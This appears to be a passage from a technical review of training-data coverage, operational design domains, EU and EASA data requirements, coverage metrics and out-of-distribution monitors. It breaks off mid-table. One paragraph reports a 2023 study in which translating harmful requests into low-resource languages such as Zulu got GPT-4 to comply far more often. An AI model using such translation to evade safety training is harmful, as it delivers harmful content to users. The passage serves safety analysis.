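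The researchers calculated how the model had performed over 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. At the alert threshold they studied, the results were:

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 |

Epic's sepsis model missed 67 percent of the hospital stays with sepsis, and 88 percent of the stays with an alert did not involve sepsis. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, compared with the values between 0.76 and 0.83 that Epic had reported. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random stay with sepsis than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

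The drop could come from differences in labels as well as from missing kinds of patients. Wong and colleagues defined sepsis by clinical criteria, while Epic's developers had relied on billing codes. A model can predict billing codes well and still miss the illness that doctors care about, which is a problem of correctness rather than coverage. The validation shows that the model performed poorly at this hospital, but comparing the two AUC figures cannot separate the effects of different patients, practices and labels.

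In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or both. They tested the networks on held-out images from the same sources and on images from elsewhere, including Indiana University, using 158,323 X-rays in all. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on images from outside hospitals.

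The network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana. One reason for the drop was that doctors had found pneumonia in 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2 percent of the NIH images. Mount Sinai supplied over nine-tenths of the pneumonia cases but only about a fifth of the other images. Ranking the images using only their source, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, gave an AUC of 0.861.

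Networks could easily exploit this. One trained to identify where an image came from was right more than 99.9 percent of the time.

Zech and colleagues tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates mattered by training on subsets of the images in which the two sources had either equal rates or rates that differed tenfold. The tenfold difference improved results on new images from the same sources, but not on images from Indiana. Because the researchers varied the rates themselves, this is evidence that the difference in rates caused the gap in performance.

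The data set had many images from both hospitals, with and without pneumonia. The problem was the correlation between hospital and disease, which a developer would not see by checking whether each hospital and each diagnosis appears in the data.

### Language models in languages with less training data

A language model's operating context is unusually hard to limit because people can write to the model in any language. Its training text is spread very unevenly across languages, with far more English than Yoruba or Zulu.

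*MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested knowledge and reasoning with the same 11,829 multiple-choice questions in each of 29 languages, so differences in subject matter cannot explain differences in scores. Across 36 models, performance was markedly worse in languages with less training data, with gaps of up to 24.3 percent. Some of this could come from translation errors, or from the way models split text into tokens, which often breaks words in less common languages into more pieces. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gaps may have narrowed since.

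A model's ability and its safety training can cover different sets of languages. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated 520 harmful requests from English into other languages. GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1 percent of them in English and about 53 percent in Zulu. When an attacker could try each request in several languages that have little training data, 79 percent of the requests succeeded.

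GPT-4 understood Zulu well enough to answer harmful requests but did not refuse them as it would have in English. A model with no Zulu would have been useless to the attacker, so learning more of a language can make a model more dangerous if its safety training in that language does not also improve. This result comes from one 2023 model and cannot be used to estimate how current models behave.

### Foreseeable conditions and unforeseen interactions

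Developers could easily have listed most of these conditions before deployment. Uber restricted its tests in Tempe by speed, road type and weather, but not by lighting, so its operational design domain included city streets at night, where people cross between junctions. The NTSB found that the company had not adequately managed the "anticipated safety risk" of its system's limitations. School buses, roadworks, floods and smoke are just as foreseeable, and Waymo had even built special behaviour for school buses. A developer who sells a clinical model to new hospitals, or a language model to people around the world, knows that the hospitals and languages will differ.

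Failures that emerged only in use usually came from an interaction between a familiar condition and some part of the system. One system endangered a woman with a bicycle because its software erased her previous positions whenever it reclassified her. Waymo's cars passed school buses after a new prediction method upset the balance between waiting and getting out of the way. The pneumonia networks could use the difference between two hospitals only because their developers had pooled the hospitals' images.

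An ODD that describes the outside world does not include such interactions, however finely it divides light, weather and road users. The interactions can also change while the outside world stays the same. School buses looked and behaved the same in September 2025 as in July, so a data set that covered them in July still covered them in September, but the cars had new software. Evidence that a system handles a condition therefore applies to a particular release, and developers need to retest the condition when they change any component that affects the response.

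## Specifying an operating context and showing that the data cover it

Listing school buses, floods and roadworks in an ODD is easy, but turning the list into instructions for collecting data is harder. A team has to decide, for example, how many images of roadworks a network needs and how many of those should show rain or darkness.

### Why developers find it hard to specify data

For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten people who work on machine learning for safety-critical products, mostly in the car and telecommunications industries. Six said that their requirements did not state how varied or complete the data should be. One team had agreed to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and then did not know what that meant. Another interviewee wanted to know how much of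 the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Even a requirement that every image contain a road does not specify what kind of road. Four interviewees said they lacked guidelines for choosing data, and some teams relied on undocumented habits.

Three interviewees blamed an unclear operational design domain (ODD). One said that an ODD "of course" translates into data requirements, but a team without a clear ODD has nothing to derive them from. Heyn and colleagues also list the difficulty that the ODD sometimes depends on what data are available, instead of determining what data are needed.

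Five interviewees found little help in the safety standards their companies used. ISO 26262 gives acceptable failure rates for car hardware, but for software it prescribes only a development process. One interviewee pointed out that it does not cover whether data are representative. (ISO/PAS 8800, a document specifically about AI in road vehicles, followed in 2024.)

The researchers interviewed ten people, two of them academics, so the study cannot show how common each problem is. They also relied on contacts at the companies to suggest interviewees. But anyone writing legal and technical requirements for data would need to answer the interviewees' questions about darkness and rain.

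### What the law and aviation guidance require

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires the training, validation and test data for a high-risk system to be relevant and representative enough for the system's intended purpose. As far as possible, the data must also be complete and free of errors. They must reflect the particular setting in which people will use the system, including its geography and how people behave there. Developers must look for gaps in the data and work out how to address them. Article 10 sets no numerical thresholds for representativeness, completeness or correctness.

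These obligations do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and border control (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as lifts and toys. The rules were delayed so that technical standards would be ready before they apply, according to the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*.

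The AI Act covers aviation separately, by amending the EU's basic aviation law. EASA is writing the detailed rules and proposed a first set in November 2025. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper (March 2024) contains the most detailed technical objectives. EASA proposed Issue 03 in June 2026 and accepted comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026). In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still described both the rules and Issue 03 as proposals, so the objectives are guidance for now.

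In Issue 02, EASA asks developers to check that their data are complete with respect to the ODD and were sampled independently from the right distribution. The test set has to cover the whole ODD, and the evaluation of the trained model has to cover all pairs of ODD parameters. EASA sets no pass thresholds, and says that assessing completeness depends on the case and usually requires extensive expert judgement. It also advises developers to set the requirements for an assessment method before choosing one, because they could otherwise pick whichever method their existing data would pass.

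### Counting combinations

In one method from EASA's guidance, developers divide the range of each parameter into intervals, which together form a grid of boxes. They then count the examples in each box, and an empty box is a possible gap in the data.

The number of boxes grows very quickly. Ten factors with five values each have

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

combinations. At one labelled image per second, a team would need 113 days to collect a single example of each, and one example is rarely enough. With ten values per factor instead of five, there would be 10 billion combinations.

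Pairs are far more manageable. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair of factors has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of values, so there are

45 × 25 = 1,125

pairs of values. Every image contains 45 of them at once.

Fifty well-chosen images are enough to include all 1,125 pairs of values for ten factors with five values each. A standard design covers every pair for up to six such factors in 25 images. Using the design twice extends it to ten factors, arranged in a table with three rows and four columns. In the first 25 images, factors in the same row always take the same value number, so the design can treat each row as one factor and has only three to cover. In the next 25, factors in the same column take the same value number, so it has four to cover. Any two factors are in different rows or different columns, so at least one set of 25 images contains every combination of their values.

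Pairwise coverage needs fewer images because it ignores larger combinations. There are 120 × 125 = 15,000 combinations of three values, and each image includes 120 of them, so 50 images can include at most 6,000. A data set of 50 images with perfect pairwise coverage therefore lacks at least 60 percent of these combinations. The pedestrian detector's gap, a child in rain at night, is a combination of three values. Pairwise coverage was mostly enough for the simulated robot arm, where the parts of the task hardly interacted, but a developer has to argue separately that the same is true of another task.

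Counts of combinations also give common and rare conditions equal weight. Measures such as blind-spot mass avoid this by weighting each condition by its probability. Some gaps in the data are harmless because the combination cannot occur, such as snow at 30 degrees Celsius. An ODD that records the relations between parameters can exclude these combinations if those relations are known.

EASA also suggests compressing the data into a two- or three-dimensional plot and looking for empty areas. This may reveal a large gap, but the plot can look full when a gap involves more factors than are plotted. EASA expects the points to fill the plot evenly and recommends thinning out dense clusters. An even spread suits completeness, but it can make the data less representative, because most real traffic or flight data cluster around ordinary conditions.

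### Comparing the data with a target distribution

To judge whether data are representative, developers need a distribution to compare them with. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, propose a procedure for choosing one for each ODD parameter. Developers should use real-world data if they have any, then data from a representative simulation, then physical reasoning, and finally expert knowledge or existing standards. If none of these is available, the parameter remains undefined until someone investigates it. Developers record the reason for each choice so that others can check it.

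The next step is to divide the parameter's range into bins. Let P be the share of a bin in the target distribution and Q its share in the data. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

D = sum over all bins of P · ln(P/Q)

It is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

The pedestrian team has 7,400 images taken by day and 2,600 taken at night. If it expects 60 percent of encounters by day and 40 percent at night, the divergence is

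0.6 · ln(0.6/0.74) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.26) = −0.126 + 0.172 = 0.046

The night term is positive because the data contain a smaller share of night images than the target. An empty bin would make the divergence infinite, so Stefani and colleagues set its share to one in a million. With 100 equally likely bins, seven empty ones are enough to raise the divergence above 0.5, which they rate as a failure. If they had used one in a billion, four would be enough.

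### Why the chi-squared test fails on large data sets

EASA's guidance mentions the chi-squared test as a possible way to compare distributions. For n examples, its statistic is

χ² = n · [sum over all bins of (Q − P)²/P]

A large value means the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Suppose the pedestrian team's target is 75 percent day and 25 percent night, while the data have 74 and 26 percent. The sum in brackets is 0.00053. For 1,000 images, χ² is 0.5, well below the usual limit of 3.84 for two bins, and the data pass. For 10,000 images with the same proportions, χ² is 5.3, and the data fail. For two million, χ² is over 1,000.

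The test checks for any difference at all, and with enough data it almost always detects one, but developers need to know whether the difference is large enough to matter. A small data set can pass simply because it contains too little evidence of a mismatch.

Stefani and colleagues had 1.97 million rows of data for each of two collision-avoidance systems. They tried the test on a parameter that should have passed easily, because the simulation produced its values in nearly equal proportions across its range. The test rejected it decisively whatever the number of bins. The test also assumes that examples are independent, but many of these rows are successive moments of the same simulated encounter.

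They replaced the test with Cramér's V, which removes the effect of sample size:

V = √(χ²/n)

The table shows the ratings they propose for both measures. These are suggestions for engineers, not limits set by EASA.

| Rating | KL divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | under 0.05 | under 0.10 |
| Good | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Moderate | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Poor | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
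| Fail | 0.50 or more | 0.40 or more |

The two scales rate the same mismatch differently. In the example with a target of 60 percent day and 40 percent night, the KL divergence of 0.046 is "excellent", but the V of 0.29 is only "moderate". The pattern is general. For small differences the KL divergence is roughly V²/2, so a V of 0.4, where failure begins, corresponds to a divergence of about 0.08, which is "good". Neither scale is based on evidence about how much mismatch a network can tolerate. Stefani and colleagues say that a formal safety argument would need limits tied to the importance of each parameter.

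### Results for aircraft collision avoidance

The two systems use neural networks to advise a pilot how to avoid another aircraft, one by recommending turns and the other by recommending climbs and descents. Stefani and colleagues took the data from earlier simulations that had not been designed for good coverage, and based all the target distributions on expert knowledge and engineering assumptions.

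| Parameter | Target | Bins with data | KL divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Climb and descent system** | | | | |
| Difference in altitude | Normal | 89.65% | 1.0382 | 0.1682 |
| Own climb or descent rate | Normal | 64.35% | 1.5507 | 0.2357 |
| Time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.0013 |
| **Turning system** | | | | |
| Distance to other aircraft | Uniform | 100% | 0.0236 | 0.0212 |
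| Bearing | Uniform | 99.41% | 1.1164 | 0.2782 |
| Relative heading | Uniform | 95.29% | 1.1599 | 0.5563 |
| Speed of other aircraft | Uniform | 100% | 0.0444 | 0.0202 |
| Time to closest approach | Uniform | 100% | 0.0019 | 0.0060 |

To pass, a parameter needs at least one example in every bin and a good or excellent rating on both measures. Four of the eight parameters pass.

The difference in altitude shows why filled bins are not enough. The data cover almost all of the range from −2,800 to 2,800 feet, but most lie within 500 feet of zero, while the target distribution is much broader. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that the target may be wrong, because dangerous encounters do concentrate at small differences in altitude. A failing score can therefore mean either that the data are wrong or that the experts guessed the target badly.

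A passing score can be just as hard to interpret. Time to closest approach decreases steadily, so recording it at regular intervals gives a uniform distribution. The researchers chose a uniform target for the turning system for this reason, which almost guaranteed the excellent match.

The simulated aircraft followed the network's advice from about 30 seconds before the closest approach, so its climb rate partly reflects the few manoeuvres the network can recommend. A different network could therefore receive a different coverage score for the same set of encounters.

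For three parameters, the KL divergence indicates failure while V indicates a good or moderate match. Stefani and colleagues attribute this to the KL divergence being sensitive to empty bins. Empty bins cannot be the main reason for the bearing parameter, where they make up less than 1 percent of the bins and contribute only about 0.05 to a divergence of 1.12.

The more likely reason is how they calculated V. For distance to the other aircraft, a V of 0.0212 implies a KL divergence of about 0.0002, roughly a hundredth of the reported value. The implied and reported values agree if the calculation also divided χ² by the number of bins minus one, and the paper's discussion mentions such a division. If so, the formula printed in the paper would give values of V about ten times as large for parameters with 100 bins. All four parameters that failed on the KL divergence would then fail on V too,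 and distance would drop from excellent to moderate, which would remove much of the apparent disagreement between the measures.

### Checking one parameter at a time

Stefani and colleagues compare each parameter with its own target. Their method does not address the joint distribution, which is how often combinations of values occur, and they treat pairwise coverage as a separate check. The pedestrian data show how much both checks can miss. The first set below is the team's original, and the second is hypothetical.

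| Conditions | Original: adults | Original: children | Alternative: adults | Alternative: children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 4,200 | 1,300 | 4,100 | 1,400 |
| Day, rain | 1,500 | 400 | 1,600 | 300 |
| Night, dry | 1,600 | 300 | 1,700 | 200 |
| Night, rain | 700 | 0 | 600 | 100 |

Both sets have the same number of images for every value and every pair of values. Any measure based on single factors or pairs therefore gives both sets the same score, but only the alternative includes children in rain at night.

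Directly comparing the joint distributions, the obvious remedy, quickly requires too much data as the number of parameters grows. The turning system has four parameters with 100 bins each and one with 20, so a joint grid has two billion boxes. Even if each of the 1.97 million rows fell into a different box, 99.9 percent of the boxes would be empty.

Images are harder still, because their content can't be reduced to a list of parameters. EASA notes that nobody can codify every possible background. For such data, its guidance describes a function that estimates the probability that a data set comes from the intended distribution. Developers check that the function gives high values for data from that distribution and low values for other data. This avoids the grid, but developers still need examples already known to be inside or outside the distribution.

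### Deriving an ODD from data

If experts cannot write down the relations between parameters, developers can try to recover them from records of real operation. Christensen and colleagues developed a method that derives the boundary of an operational design domain from recorded samples.

**A kernel around each sample.** A kernel is a function that equals 1 at the sample and falls towards 0 with distance. For a single parameter, it is

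affinity = exp(−½ · (distance/width)²)

With a kernel width of 1, a point at distance 1 has an affinity of 0.61, and a point at distance 2 has 0.14. The algorithm sets the widths from the data, giving samples with close neighbours wide kernels that bridge the gaps between them and isolated samples narrow ones. For 1,000 samples, the widest kernel is about 2.6 times the typical distance between nearest neighbours. The algorithm first removes duplicates, so recording the same state many times does not enlarge the ODD.

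**Combining the kernels.** The overall affinity of a point is

1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)(1 − a₃)…

where a₁, a₂ and so on are its affinities to the individual samples. A point midway between two samples, at distance 1 from each, has an overall affinity of 1 − 0.39² = 0.85. A point at the same height on one kernel but with no second sample nearby has only 0.61.

**Choosing a threshold.** A point belongs to the ODD if its affinity reaches a threshold. Developers set some samples aside, calculate their affinities and choose the threshold so that only an acceptable share, such as 10 percent, falls below it. The method then wrongly excludes at most about 10 percent of future samples, as long as they come from the same source as the ones set aside.

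Developers may also have records of conditions that do not belong in the operational design domain (ODD). If the affinity at any of these points exceeds a set limit, the algorithm narrows the kernel that contributes most to it, and repeats this until every known outside point is below the limit. In 72 tests on artificial ODDs, this always succeeded, and it excluded at most 5 percent of the valid points that the ODD had previously included. The limit applies only at the recorded points, so an unsafe region with no records can remain inside the ODD.

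### Why a convex hull can enclose unsafe conditions

A simpler way to draw a boundary is the convex hull, the smallest shape that contains all the samples and every straight line between them. In two dimensions, it resembles a rubber band stretched around the samples. If a drone has recorded safe flights on all sides of a no-fly zone, the convex hull of its positions includes the no-fly zone.

Christensen and colleagues compared the two methods on artificial ODDs with known boundaries. They measured the overlap between the true and estimated regions as a share of the area covered by either, so 1 is a perfect match.

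| Shape of the true ODD | Kernel method | Convex hull |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate areas | 0.855 | 0.488 |
| Banana | 0.775 | 0.338 |
| Ring | 0.892 | 0.898 |

The convex hull scores slightly higher on the ring even though it fills the hole. The kernel method excludes most of the hole but adds a thin margin along the edges. The score measures both errors only by area, although they may have very different consequences for safety.

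They also took 622,110 recorded states of the climb and descent system and treated a region containing 62,192 of them as outside the ODD. The convex hull of the remaining states wrongly included 54.7 percent of test points from that region, compared with 4.2 percent for the kernel method. When they supplied recorded points from the region as known outside points, the kernel method's error fell to 0.55 percent.

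The convex hull is a weak baseline, however. In two-dimensional tests, established statistical methods for estimating where data lie ranked points about as well as the kernel method, and the best did slightly better. Christensen and colleagues value their method mainly because the same data always produce the same ODD, regardless of sample order, which makes the result easier to audit.

More parameters make the method less reliable. In an artificial test with five parameters and sparse data, the overlap was at most 0.03 with the default rule for kernel widths and a threshold of 0.5. A different width setting raised the overlap to as much as 0.59. Choosing the threshold from held-out samples still kept the share of wrongly excluded samples at its target, but the shape of the ODD depended strongly on the kernel width.

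### When the data define their own target

An ODD drawn from data describes the recorded conditions, which may be narrower than the conditions in which developers intend the network to work. The results for aircraft show the size of this gap.

Christensen and colleagues knew the intended ranges for both collision-avoidance systems, so they could compare the intended ODDs with those derived from data. They set the thresholds to exclude 10 percent of new samples from the same source. More than 99 percent of the test points that the derived ODDs accepted were inside the intended ODD. But the derived ODDs rejected 41 percent of the intended test points for the climb and descent system and 54 percent for the turning system, because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of the intended ODD.

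The exact percentages depend on the choice of test points, half of which the researchers spread evenly over slightly enlarged parameter ranges. Still, the difference between 10 percent and 41 or 54 percent shows how much a check on held-out samples from the same recordings can miss.

If developers then measure coverage against the derived ODD, they will find high coverage almost by construction. Suppose the pedestrian team defines its ODD as the seven combinations in its images. The data now cover the whole ODD, and the child in rain at night counts as outside the ODD instead of as a gap in the data, but the car is just as likely to meet such a child. The new ODD matches the conditions the car drives in only if the team also prevents the car from driving where it might meet one, which would probably mean keeping it off ordinary streets on rainy nights.

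An ODD derived from recorded data can also be too broad. Christensen and colleagues warn that it will include unsafe conditions if the records do. Someone therefore still has to judge whether the system should operate in each recorded condition.

A derived ODD is more useful for comparison with an intended ODD than as a replacement for it. Conditions inside the intended ODD but outside the derived one are candidates for new data collection. Conditions inside only the derived ODD may be real situations that the experts overlooked, or may come from data that do not belong in the project. For this comparison, the intended ODD must come from something other than the data. Under Article 10, data are likewise judged against a system's intended purpose. EASA asks developers to reassess the ODD itself when they verify the data, which lets them correct it but also lets them shrink it until the data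 fit.

### Whether coverage scores predict behaviour

These measures are useful for safety only if they help predict what a network will do. Stefani and colleagues did not test whether the collision-avoidance networks perform better when coverage scores are higher. Christensen and colleagues tested how well one region matches another, which also concerns the data rather than a network's errors.

EASA treats completeness and representativeness as prerequisites for good performance on unseen data. Learning theory supports this for representativeness, but its standard guarantees concern only average error, which can be low even when a network fails in rare conditions.

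The best experimental support comes from the simulated robot arm, which generally did better on unseen tasks when its training tasks covered more pairs. But in the experiment with bird features, a coverage score based on the labelled data would have fallen without any clear change in performance.

For a direct test, researchers could build many training sets of equal size but different coverage scores, train several networks on each, and measure their errors on separately collected data from across the intended ODD. They would also have to check whether the score predicts errors better than a simpler measure, such as the number of examples in the rarest condition. The two pedestrian data sets would be a demanding case because, if detectors trained on the second set find more children in rain at night, no score based on single factors or pairs could have predicted the difference.

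## Detecting uncovered inputs during operation

Developers who cannot cover the whole operating context can try to make the system recognise unfamiliar inputs. A runtime monitor checks during operation whether an input resembles the data behind the network. If it does not, the system can stop, hand over to a person or fall back on a simpler function. Researchers call this task out-of-distribution detection. (Its usual abbreviation, OOD, is easily confused with ODD.)

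Most monitors give each input a familiarity score and raise an alarm if the score falls below a threshold. An alarm on a familiar input is a false alarm, and an unfamiliar input that raises no alarm is a miss. Raising the threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms. Researchers usually set the threshold so that 5 percent of familiar test inputs raise an alarm, and then report the miss rate.

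### Outside the ODD or rare within it

Detecting that a car has left its ODD takes different checks from detecting an input that is inside the ODD but missing from the training data. A car whose ODD includes only dry and rainy weather has left it when the car encounters snow. A child in rain at night is inside the pedestrian team's ODD but missing from its training data.

Sensors can often detect when a system leaves its ODD. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes such a check for a self-parking car. It sets measurable limits for each condition, such as light in lux, rain in centimetres per hour and visibility in metres. During operation, the car compares its measurements with these limits and uses them to estimate how likely its object detector is to work correctly. Such a check would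 raise no alarm for the child, because night, rain and pedestrians are all within the limits.

Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, address conditions that are inside the ODD but rare in the data. They describe each driving scene by which of nine patterns it contains, such as entering a roundabout or approaching a pedestrian crossing. They then count the training scenes with the same set of patterns, c, and choose a number n that they consider sufficient:

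competence = [min(n, c)/n] × (1 − complexity)

Complexity runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the variety of objects, the number of obstacles, and the speed and closeness of other road users. If n is 1,000, a scene with 250 matches and a complexity of 0.4 scores 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. Braat and colleagues report that the score correlates with the performance of a trained route planner. However, the recorded scenes are only half a second apart, so one slow trip around a roundabout adds many matches.

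None of the nine patterns involves weather, light or the age of a pedestrian. Adding these conditions would not fully solve the pedestrian team's problem, because a monitor can count only the conditions it recognises. It would have to recognise a child in rain at night, which the detector may be unable to do. The team could instead raise an alarm on every rainy night, but the alarm would then also go off for adults, whom its data already cover in those conditions.

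### Three ways to score familiarity

Other monitors need no list of conditions because they use the network's own outputs or internal activity.

**Confidence.** A classifier computes a raw score z for each class and converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of class k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …]

The simplest monitor uses the largest probability as its familiarity score. Energy-based monitors instead use ln[exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …], which preserves the overall level of the raw scores. For example, the raw scores (10, 6, 5) and (5, 1, 0) both give a largest probability of 97.6 percent, but their energy-based scores are about 10 and 5. Only the energy-based monitor can detect the weaker response to the second input.

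**Distance or density.** These monitors measure how far an input's internal representation z lies from those of the training data. The Mahalanobis distance uses the mean μ of the training representations and their covariance Σ, which describes how they vary:

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. A deviation of 3 from the training mean adds 9 to the squared Mahalanobis distance d² for the first feature but only 0.09 for the second, where such deviations are common. Related methods measure the distance to the nearest training examples or estimate how densely the training data fill each region.

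A network that processes text represents each token separately, and averaging these representations can hide what is unusual about the text. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which familiar texts have token representations near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while unfamiliar texts have them near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0). The paper's method instead learns several weighted averages that emphasise different tokens.

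**Activation patterns.** *nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018), an early toolkit for car software, records which neurons in a chosen layer are on or off for each training example. During operation, it warns if an input produces a pattern not in the record.

In *Application of the Neural Network Dependability Kit in Real-World Environments* (2020), Sahu, Vállez and colleagues applied the toolkit to a network that detects diabetic eye disease. They compared activation patterns by Hamming distance, the number of neurons whose on-off states differ. A few images produced patterns absent from the training data, yet the network classified them with at least 92 percent confidence. A monitor based on confidence would probably have accepted them. Sahu and colleagues do not report whether the classifications were correct, so the new patterns may have been harmless.

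### Why a monitor has the same problem as the network

A monitor also learns from examples, and it cannot learn which inputs to reject if all its examples are covered inputs. Ben-Kish and colleagues argue this informally using the gate described earlier, which applies newly trained weights only to inputs that resemble the new training data. A gate can err by rejecting inputs inside the support of its training data or by accepting inputs outside it.

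Training lowers the gate's average loss over covered inputs. Suppose someone alters a trained gate so that it also accepts some region outside the support. No training example lies in that region, so the average loss stays the same, and training does not favor the original gate, even with more covered data.

Adding examples of inputs to reject helps only where those examples lie. Suppose inputs are numbers from −10 to 10, the covered data lie between 0 and 1, and the examples to reject lie between 2 and 3. A gate that accepts everything below 1.5 makes no training errors, but it also accepts every number from −10 to 0.

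The missing information must therefore come from an assumption or from other data. Ben-Kish and colleagues compare several sources:

- A gate can accept only inputs within a fixed distance of a training example. Any wrongly accepted input then lies close to the support, but the gate has to store many examples. Their version needed about 5.67 gigabytes.
- A gate can assume that the data follow a distribution of a certain shape. This takes little memory but fails if the shape is wrong. For data between −3 and −2 and between 2 and 3, a single bell curve peaks at zero, so any threshold that accepts both groups also accepts the empty space between them.
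- A gate can learn to reject random points from the whole input space. With many dimensions, very few of these points fall near the covered region, so the gate may need an enormous number of them.

Their own gate uses both an assumption and other data. It fits one mixture of bell curves to the new training data and another to a small sample of general text, and opens when the input has a higher density under the first mixture than under the second. The gate still opened on about 16 percent of tokens from mathematics, programming and instruction-following tasks outside its training data.

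Averaging the gate's decisions over successive tokens reduced this to 5 percent. Averaging works because neighbouring tokens usually belong to the same task, but it also delays the gate's response to a change. At the strongest setting the researchers tried, a gate that has been open for a long time closes only at the seventh consecutive unfamiliar token. A similar delay could matter in a car when a child steps into the road.

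### When detection is learnable

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend their 2022 conference paper and ask when an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones alone. They define unfamiliar inputs as those from classes absent from training. An algorithm succeeds if its error approaches the lowest possible as the amount of training data grows, at a rate that holds for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

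No algorithm succeeds if the pairs of distributions may be arbitrary. One obstacle is that an input both distributions can produce has no single correct answer. Even without such overlap, detection with ordinary fully connected networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that the result offers little practical reassurance.

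Fang and colleagues also prove that a detector can be learned in some narrower settings, such as when images differ clearly from the training data in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability so that the amount of data needed may depend on the unknown distributions. Separate supports for familiar and unfamiliar inputs still do not guarantee that detection is learnable, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Detection becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance τ from the familiar support.

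In that case, a monitor can accept every input within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training set grows. If the familiar support also has a known maximum width, a single sample size is enough for all the distributions.

The pedestrian team has no such distance. A child in rain at night may look more like an adult in the same conditions than two familiar images look like each other. The child is also a pedestrian, a class the detector was trained on, so even a perfect method for detecting new classes would not flag the image.

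### Miss rates depend on the unfamiliar test data

Researchers choose the unfamiliar inputs used to benchmark monitors, and that choice can affect the results more than the choice of monitor. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 monitoring methods on one image classifier, EVA02-L. The table gives the lowest miss rate any method achieved on each test set at a 5 percent false-alarm rate.

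| Unfamiliar images | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% |
| NINCO | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% |
| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

The best method varied between test sets, so developers who do not know which unfamiliar inputs to expect would probably do worse.

Fi-ImageNet-1k consists of 655 images from ImageNet's own validation set that show none of its 1,000 classes, although the original annotators labelled each with one. These images were collected in the same way as the images of known classes, so a monitor cannot detect them by recognising a different source. But they are unusually confusing, since annotators mistook them for known classes, and most unfamiliar images in operation may be easier to detect. Some older test sets wrongly include images of known classes, so a monitor that correctly accepts those images is scored as having missed unfamiliar ones.

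The researchers also tested models that match images with written names. These models can compare an image's similarity to the 1,000 known names with its similarity to a list of other names. SigLIP2-g's miss rate was 71.8 percent without a list of other names, 51.3 percent with a language model's list of similar objects, and 6.0 percent with the correct names of the unfamiliar objects. The model could already represent the difference between known and unfamiliar objects, but using it for detection required information about what lay outside the known classes, much as the theory of the gate suggests.

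*ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on photographs of food and other small objects taken in an industrial sorting machine. It used two false-alarm rates because a factory can seldom afford to throw away 5 percent of its good products. The table gives average miss rates for three methods. GRAM, which examines how features in several layers vary together, performed best overall.

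| Unfamiliar images | False alarms | GRAM | Mahalanobis distance | Largest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other foods | 5% | 35.7% | 48.2% | 68.8% |
| Other foods | 1% | 54.6% | 68.3% | 87.8% |
| Non-food objects | 5% | 19.8% | 36.9% | 60.7% |
| Non-food objects | 1% | 36.9% | 58.3% | 82.5% |
| Unrelated photographs | 5% | 0.0% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
| Unrelated photographs | 1% | 0.0% | 35.5% | 75.8% |

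In a task with almonds as the familiar products, GRAM missed 90.6 percent of wood pellets and 57.6 percent of cigarette butts at a 5 percent false-alarm rate. A developer who tested it only on unrelated photographs would think the problem solved. *BootOOD* also notes that methods which leave the trained network unchanged often stop improving when unfamiliar inputs resemble known classes.

Language models show the same pattern. Hofmann and colleagues tested a model trained to summarise BBC news articles, again at 5 percent false alarms.

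| Unfamiliar text | Learned averages (AP-OOD) | Mahalanobis distance | Probability of the output |
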